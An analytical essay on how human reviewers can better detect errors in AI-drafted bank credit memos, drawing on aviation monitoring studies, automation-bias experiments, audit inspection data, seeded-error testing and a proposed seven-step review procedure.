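Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, analysed 200 reports of monitoring errors that airline crews had sent to NASA's confidential reporting system. Of these, 187 explained how the error was discovered. The crew noticed it in 100 cases, air traffic control noticed it in 84, and onboard alerts revealed it in only 23 (some errors were discovered in more than one way). Controllers catch so many of these errors because they can see the aircraft's altitude without relying on the crew to check it.

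Even this feedback often came late. In the reports that gave figures, aircraft had strayed from their assigned altitude by 1,100 feet on average, more than the 1,000 feet that normally separated aircraft at most altitudes. Still, an aircraft can stray that far within seconds or minutes, so the crew would have remembered what they had been doing.

Pilots also get little feedback on how well they monitor, though they get much better feedback on how they fly. Every error in the NASA reports had some adverse consequence, but most lapses in monitoring have none. If the crew has programmed the right altitude, the aircraft levels off there whether or not anyone is watching. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group therefore listed the lack of feedback as a barrier to good monitoring. Pilots may notice indirect signs that their monitoring is slipping, such as a missed callout, but they have to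 look for them.

If a reviewer's memo is late, she hears about it the same day, but if it contains an error, she may never find out. This could teach her to work faster at the expense of accuracy.

### How airlines look for hidden lapses

Airlines look for these lapses before they cause accidents by using simulators, where an instructor can make an instrument fail and see whether the crew notices. Normal flights rarely reveal this. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which experienced pilots saw a wrong indication of what the autopilot was doing during a climb. None of them reported it, although the researchers had told them to report anything unusual. Eye tracking showed that about a third never looked directly at it, so the others must have looked without noticing the problem, which an instructor could not have learned from watching only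 where they looked.

Simulator training has not always covered monitoring well. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 failed to notice that the aircraft had lost 50 knots of speed in 22 seconds. It stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators found that the airline's training had not specifically emphasised monitoring. A US rule issued in 2013 gave airlines until March 2019 to include monitoring in scenario-based training.

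Airlines also analyse recorded flight data, which can reveal an unstable approach even if the landing was safe. But the data don't show whether the pilot monitoring was watching the speed. Confidential reports can explain what the crew was doing and thinking, though pilots can't report errors they never noticed, and they may describe the ones they did notice in a flattering way.

Observers in the cockpit, like those on Berman's 60 flights, can fill some of these gaps. In more than 15,000 observations worldwide, observers rated 20% to 24% of crews poor or marginal at monitoring, depending on the phase of flight.

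Different people learn from these sources. A simulator instructor can discuss a missed failure with the crew right away. Flight data and incident reports may mainly help the airline, for example by showing that many crews make the same mistake on one approach. The airline can then change the procedure even if the pilots never hear about their own lapses. A bank could likewise learn from missed errors without telling each reviewer, but the reviewers would not become more skilled as a result.

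### What reaches a desk, and when

Reviewers can learn about missed errors from several sources, but most are slow or incomplete. The delays below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measured averages, except for the inspection figures.

| Source | What it might reveal | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client complaint | A wrong fact about the client | Days to months |
| Regulator's query | A disclosure that looks inconsistent or incomplete | Weeks to months after filing |
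| Audit inspection | Missing evidence or inadequate checks | Months for the firm, well over a year for the public |
| Restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts | A serious error in the accounts | Often a year or more |
| Loan default | A borrower who can't pay, for whatever reason | Often several years |

Complaints are the fastest way for reviewers to learn that they missed something, but they are one-sided. The wholesaler would probably object if the memo overstated its interest. But the draft understates it, which makes the wholesaler look safer, so it has little reason to complain.

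Defaults are hard to learn from even when they happen quickly, because a borrower may default after a memo correctly estimated a 3% chance of default, or repay in full despite a serious error in the memo. Suppose a bank makes 200 loans, 199 based on sound memos and one on a memo with a serious error. If loans with sound memos default 3% of the time and the error triples that risk to 9%, the bank can expect about six defaults. Any given default has only about a 1.5% chance of being the loan with the flawed memo, and that loan has a 91% chance of being repaid.

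A manager who blames the reviewer for every default would therefore nearly always be wrong. The bank can judge the review only by reopening the memo and comparing it with the information available at the time. Even then, knowing that the wholesaler failed could make a risk look more obvious than it was. Most of the errors would be in memos for loans that were repaid, so the bank should reopen some of those too.

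### What audit inspections measure

Auditors get more systematic feedback than most reviewers because the PCAOB inspects a selection of their work. The most common measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest rates for the six largest US firms:

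| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB's 2025 inspections generally covered audits of 2024 accounts, and it published the results in August 2026. The firms heard earlier because they receive a draft of the report, but the public waited about 20 months after the end of the financial year. If the timetable stays the same, the public will learn in 2027 how inspectors judged audits of 2025 accounts. By then, the firms may have replaced the AI tools they used for those audits.

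A deficiency rate doesn't measure the share of errors that auditors missed. One of Deloitte's three deficient audits, for example, lacked tests of the client's controls over the prices it used to record revenue, but the prices may all have been right. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts contain a material error, and none of the three led to a restatement. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, so an audit in which they find no deficiency may still contain errors.

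The rate doesn't describe a typical audit either, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for specific topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48. None of the 12 random audits was deficient, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if 22% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient. The PCAOB also warns that results may not be comparable between years or firms, because inspectors examine a different mix of work each time.

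We can't tell whether AI caused the improvement. Jenkins (2026), in *AI*, quotes EY as calling the improvement the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including AI. But EY also simplified its audits, trained its staff and changed their pay. The improvement also predates the generative and agentic tools that EY introduced in 2026, which are more relevant to AI drafts.

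The regulator may have changed as well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the fall from 20% to 8% is too large to be due to chance, and that 8% is well below the 14% to 17% that earlier trends would suggest. The post notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. It suggests that the board or the Commission removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. Better audits and more lenient inspections could both have contributed.

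*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a staff report that found improvement across a broad range of firms. We would expect that under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right. Future comparisons may become even harder because the PCAOB's chair plans to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

The published rates combine audits that used AI in different ways, or perhaps not at all. To isolate the effect of AI, a firm could randomly assign an AI tool to some of its audits and have inspectors examine both groups without knowing which audits used it.

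### One missed error every five years

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 drafts a year, 2% of them contain a serious error, and she catches 75% of these errors. She then catches three serious errors a year and misses one. If one in five missed errors ever comes to light, she will hear about one every five years on average. She may have changed jobs by then, and the bank will probably have replaced the AI drafting tool.

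Suppose a colleague with the same workload catches only 50% of errors. He misses two a year and learns of one of them every two and a half years. After five years, there is about a 40% chance that he has heard of no more misses than the first reviewer has. Neither they nor their manager could reliably tell who is the better reviewer from the misses they hear about.

Rechecking a small sample of finished drafts would probably not reveal a rare error. If a reviewer missed an error in one of her 200 drafts, a random sample of 20 would have only a 10% chance of including that draft. The bank could recheck all 200, but that would double the work.

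### Seeded errors

A bank can give a reviewer much faster feedback by placing known errors in some drafts and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. If she catches 75% of them, 20 planted errors a year would give her five misses to learn from, or 25 in the five years it takes to hear about one real miss. Work by Hogarth and colleagues offers some support for this approach. When they let people experience simulated outcomes one after another, people gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that they usually get wrong, although finding errors in a memo is a different skill.

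Airports use this method, called threat image projection, to test baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to a real bag's X-ray, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial and whether she spotted it. Screeners can get this feedback much more often than bankers can, because they see far more bags than bankers see memos.

Researchers have planted errors in audit papers for experiments, but planting them in everyday financial work is still mostly a proposal. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that firms periodically insert errors into AI output, record which ones reviewers find, and share the results anonymously with the team. Each reviewer should also hear privately about her own misses, because a team average doesn't show which of her checks failed. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with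 low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If p is her true catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. In most years she would find between 11 and 18 of the 20, so her measured rate could be anything from 55% to 90% without any change in her work. Two equally good reviewers would differ by at least 15 points about a third of the time. A bonus based on these scores would mostly reward luck. But if ten similar reviewers each get 20 errors, the standard error of their average is only about 3 points, which is good enough to notice if a new version of the tool makes the whole team much less careful.

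The estimate also depends on which errors the bank inserts. Wrong digits are easy to insert, but a reviewer who finds most of them may still miss misapplied rules. The bank should include both, and it can test whether reviewers notice missing content by deleting a correct paragraph, such as the one on the supermarket chain. It also needs to count how often reviewers flag correct passages, or they could improve their scores by questioning everything.

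Seeding also changes how reviewers work. If the 20 errors are in separate drafts that were otherwise free of serious errors, the share of drafts with a serious error rises from 2% to 12%. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so the reviewer may catch more real ones, but she will probably also raise more false flags. Her catch rate during a month of seeding might therefore be higher than her rate for the rest of the year. And if she learns that no draft contains more than one seeded error, she may stop looking once she has found it.

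The most serious risk is that a seeded error stays in the document. If the reviewer misses five seeded errors a year and the bank fails to remove one in ten of those, seeding adds an average of half an error a year to the one real error she misses. The bank can prevent this by seeding a separate copy, transferring only her corrections of real errors to the unseeded original, and blocking the seeded copy from reaching the credit committee.

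## Which changes to the review process raise the catch rate

Seeded errors can show a bank that its reviewers miss too much, but not how to fix the problem. Some simple remedies seem weak. In the experiments described so far, a small bonus and instructions to verify made no clear difference, and people who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures. Teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. More substantial measures change who is accountable for a check, what the reviewer sees first, or which items she checks.

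### Making reviewers answerable for their checks

A reviewer may check less because she feels the tool or a colleague is responsible for the result. A bank could respond by telling her she will have to explain how she checked the memo.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability reduced omission and commission errors among professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

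This pattern appeared only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may have made pilots check more, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, or pilots who had checked a lot may afterwards have described themselves as accountable. Imposed accountability may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their flying.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes a parallel experiment in which students who felt accountable also checked more and made fewer errors. Imposing accountability on students may work too. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference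 disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Accountability may help students more because they have less at stake in a laboratory task than pilots have in their work. A reviewer who already signs every memo may be more like the pilots, and so may benefit less from added accountability.

Accountability can also backfire. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people may make worse decisions if they try to anticipate a third party's preferences. If the reviewer answers to a manager who wants the wholesaler's business, she may look for reasons to approve the memo. It would be safer for her to answer to someone outside the lending team who judges her on how she checked the memo rather than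 on whether the loan goes through.

The reviewer should also record her checks as she makes them. The pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, and a reviewer who explains her work a month later may likewise misremember seeing the interest figure in the accounts. Keeping the record takes only a few minutes. A bigger drawback could be extra false flags, if she questions sound passages to protect herself.

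### Forming a view before opening the draft

If a reviewer opens the draft first, she starts from its answers and may consider only the risks it lists. She can avoid this by writing down the main risks and her own values for a few key figures before opening it, much as the FRC suggests for auditors.

The best evidence comes from a study by Swaroop and colleagues that used timed logic puzzles. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed its bad advice less often but took about a third longer.

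Ways to force people to think before they accept an AI's answer include having them give their own answer first and making them wait for the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

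| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forced reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection recovered almost half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its suggestion, but it made no significant difference over all meals. The averages imply that it reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. If so, people gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right, and forced reflection would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. Given this rough estimate, a bank with a good tool might not want to force reflection on every figure. It makes more sense for the few figures where a missed error would do far more harm than a false flag.

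Participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that lets its reviewers choose their favourite software product may therefore get the product that helps them least.

### Questioning the draft's assumptions

A more recent experiment used a language model and tasks closer to document review. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed five short documents written by GPT-4o, such as an analysis of product reviews, together with the model's plan for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a flawed step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the document.

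Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who had looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who had considered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. Asking both questions did not help more than asking about assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

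The paper's statistical model conflicts with its raw results. People who looked for assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but in the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). The model also has people doing better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. Perhaps the researchers accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case, looking for assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of being accurate (1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2). As it stands, the experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than "what if", but it does not support the claim that asking questions is better than asking none.

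The questions didn't noticeably increase participants' mental workload. In a credit memo, listing assumptions could expose problems that checking figures would miss, such as a forecast of 6% sales growth when the contracts support only 2%.

### Explanations and source links

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations, which are meant to help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, mainly made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Across three datasets, people working with an AI about as accurate as themselves did better than either the people or the AI alone, and explanations did not increase this benefit.

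Whether an explanation helps reviewers catch errors may depend on whether it makes an error easier to find. "The company has a strong balance sheet" is an argument for approving the loan and gives the reviewer nothing to check. "Debt of €6 million, excluding €1 million of leases" lets her check whether the loan agreement defines debt the same way. The loan officers in Lu's study also overruled their algorithm more accurately when they could see which factors it had relied on.

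Source links reduce the time it takes to look up figures. If a link cuts the time to trace a figure from three minutes to one, a reviewer with half an hour could trace 30 of a memo's 40 figures instead of 10. Her expected catch rate for wrong figures would rise from 25% to 75%. The one minute is a guess, and the calculation assumes that she uses the links and recognises every error she sees.

A reviewer may not use links to the sources. In Skitka's flight task, students often followed the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges were on the same screen. A stricter design would open the source, hide the draft's figure and ask the reviewer to type in the one she finds, which the software would then compare with the draft's. Approving the draft would no longer be easier than correcting it, because she would have to type a number either way. This would take longer than clicking a link,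 and it wouldn't help if she accurately copied a number from the wrong row.

### Item-by-item checklists

A checklist can help reviewers catch missing content because it doesn't depend on what the draft mentions. For the wholesaler, it might include the share of sales to the largest customer, the end date of the warehouse lease and the debts due within a year. The reviewer should have to enter a value and a page number for each item, since she can tick a box without looking. The checklist will still miss any risk that nobody thought to include.

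The evidence for checklists in document review is mostly indirect. Airline crews rely on them, but the crews Berman observed often departed from the prescribed procedure. In the emissions experiment, participants missed most errors about the reporting rules even though the rules were on every screen. But participants could consult the rules without having to answer questions about them, so the result is weak evidence about a stricter checklist that requires answers.

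Williams argues that courts and bar associations in New York have substituted checklists, training and mandatory review for evidence about how often legal AI tools fail. A bank could make the same mistake by counting completed checklists. It would learn more by giving reviewers drafts with planted omissions and comparing how often they notice them with and without the checklist.

### Sending only some items to a person

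Reviewers have limited time, so a bank might let AI handle some items alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines how to choose those items. Online participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

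In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability estimate for every statement. When the estimate was 50%, and therefore uninformative, participants were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

This suggests a rule for dividing the work. If the AI's estimate is x, its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees the estimate is right. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide when its chance of being right is higher than V(x), and the person should decide the remaining cases.

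A second stage tested this rule against alternatives, with a total of 80,000 statements to judge:

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

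Dividing the work between the AI and a person was more accurate than having the person decide everything with AI help, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements barely helped. When people decided everything, telling them only whether a statement was probably false, uncertain or probably true worked as well as giving a precise percentage.

Participants did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50%. Displaying the AI's confidence can therefore direct a reviewer's effort toward less certain statements, but it also makes her less likely to catch a mistake when the AI is confident.

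The paper also estimates that an ideal program combining participants' answers with the AI's estimates could reach 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% in the table. But the participants had already seen the AI's estimate, so we can't infer from this what a bank would gain by having reviewers form their own view first.

Because GPT-4o is an old model, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated for a 2026 version of the paper what the results would be with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Having a person decide every case with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Dividing the cases between Sol and people, with people deciding 14% of them, would raise accuracy above Sol's own only slightly, to 86.7%. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than estimated, because 12 of the 20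 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

A bank shouldn't copy the 69% threshold, which suited people who were often wrong themselves. If a reviewer with the accounts in front of her gets 98% of figures right, the AI should decide alone only where it is right more than 98% of the time, leaving aside the cost of her time. The bank would also have to test whether the tool's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy on credit memos. The method can't flag missing content for human review, because it only sends a person items that are in the draft.

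### A review procedure for one credit memo

Reviewers can combine several of these measures with airline practice. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot states what she is about to do, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* recommends, but doesn't test, similar habits for office work with AI: a named "captain", a one-page briefing on assumptions and limits, and a five-minute debriefing.

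For the wholesaler's €4 million loan, the bank could name one person as preparer, who runs the tool and answers for the draft, and another as reviewer, who answers for the checks and does not edit the text. They would then proceed as follows:

1. **Briefing.** Before running the tool, the preparer states which files it will read and which assumptions it should use, such as counting leases as debt only if the loan agreement does. The reviewer confirms these against the agreement.
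2. **Search for missing content.** With the draft still closed, the reviewer reads the notes to the accounts, fills in the checklist and writes down the five largest risks. This is where she should find the supermarket chain.
3. **Independent recalculation.** She works out the ten figures that matter most to the loan, including interest cover, from the accounts.
4. **Comparison.** She opens the draft, compares it with her risks and figures, and traces ten of the other 30 figures, chosen at random.
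5. **Assumptions.** The preparer lists every assumption in the finished draft, and the reviewer questions each one.
6. **Sign-off or stop.** The reviewer may not sign if a key figure differs without explanation, a major risk is missing or a cited source doesn't exist.
7. **Record.** She notes each error, its type and the step that revealed it, and tells the preparer.

The times below are estimates, based on three minutes per figure and a fairly short set of accounts. They count both people's time.

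| Step | Minutes | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing | 20 | Analogy with airline briefings |
| Search for missing content | 60 | Analogy, with some support from puzzles that people answered before seeing the AI's advice |
| Independent recalculation | 30 | Experiments on simpler tasks |
| Comparison | 45 | Direct evidence that people with the source in view catch most wrong digits |
| Assumptions | 30 | One experiment with AI drafts, with unclear results |
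| Sign-off or stop | 5 | Analogy with the rule on unstable approaches |
| Record | 10 | Analogy, with some support from pilots' false memories |
| Total | 200 | |

Dividing the work into roles also has some experimental support, since Cymek's participants kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own performance. But none of these experiments tested the whole procedure, or tested any of its steps on credit memos.

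A written rule for stopping is not enough. Airlines have such a rule for unstable approaches, and most of the crews Berman saw in one continued anyway. The bank's software could keep the memo out of the committee's papers until the preparer has fixed the problem and the reviewer has checked it again. Someone outside the lending team could make exceptions, but only with a written reason. If one memo in four needs an extra hour of work, this adds an average of 15 minutes per memo, for a total of about 3.6 hours.

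The record helps the bank decide how to divide review time between checks. If it showed, for example, that the search finds a serious gap in one memo out of ten while the random tracing finds almost nothing, the bank could shift time from the tracing to the search. But reviewers may stop writing down what they find if the bank uses the record to punish preparers. Shively and colleagues explain that airline crew members can point out errors with less stigma because their training treats errors as inevitable.

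Even with all seven steps, the reviewer traces only half of the figures. If errors are spread evenly, she will miss half of the wrong figures, though she should catch any errors in the ten that matter most. After she has finished, the bank could have a different AI model compare the 20 figures she didn't trace with their sources.

### When checking costs more than drafting by hand

Checking AI drafts this closely could take as much time as the AI saves. *Flight Deck to Desktop* reports that junior consultants at McKinsey passed on invented facts from the firm's chatbot, and that checking those facts used up the time the chatbot had saved until the firm assigned people to supervise AI-written presentations. The article doesn't say how much time the supervision took.

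The procedure still saves time on the wholesaler's memo. It takes 3.6 hours, compared with eight hours for drafting by hand and checking in the earlier example. That is a saving of 55%, less than the 74% the bank would save by keeping the old two-hour check. The saving also depends heavily on how long the search for missing content takes. If the accounts are long and the search takes four hours instead of one, the total rises to 6.6 hours and most of the saving is lost.

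For small loans, the procedure can easily take more time than it saves. Suppose an analyst can write a memo on a €50,000 overdraft in an hour and a colleague can check it in 20 minutes. The briefing, search and record alone would take 90 minutes. The bank would do better to write such memos by hand, use a much shorter review or, if the tool is accurate enough, skip the review.

The reply to the objection is that the bank doesn't have to check everything equally. A check is worth making if

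chance of an error × catch rate × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, and each check takes three minutes of the reviewer's time, which costs €4. If a wrong interest cover would cost the bank €20,000 on average, checking it is worth €180. If a wrong founding year for a competitor would cost €50, checking it is worth 45 cents. The reviewer should check the interest cover whatever confidence the tool reports, and can usually skip the founding year.

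The bank has to guess most of these numbers at first, and some errors are worse than they look. A wrong founding year, for example, might mean that the tool has confused two companies. The reviewer should therefore still check a few unimportant figures at random, because otherwise the bank would not find out if the tool started getting them wrong.
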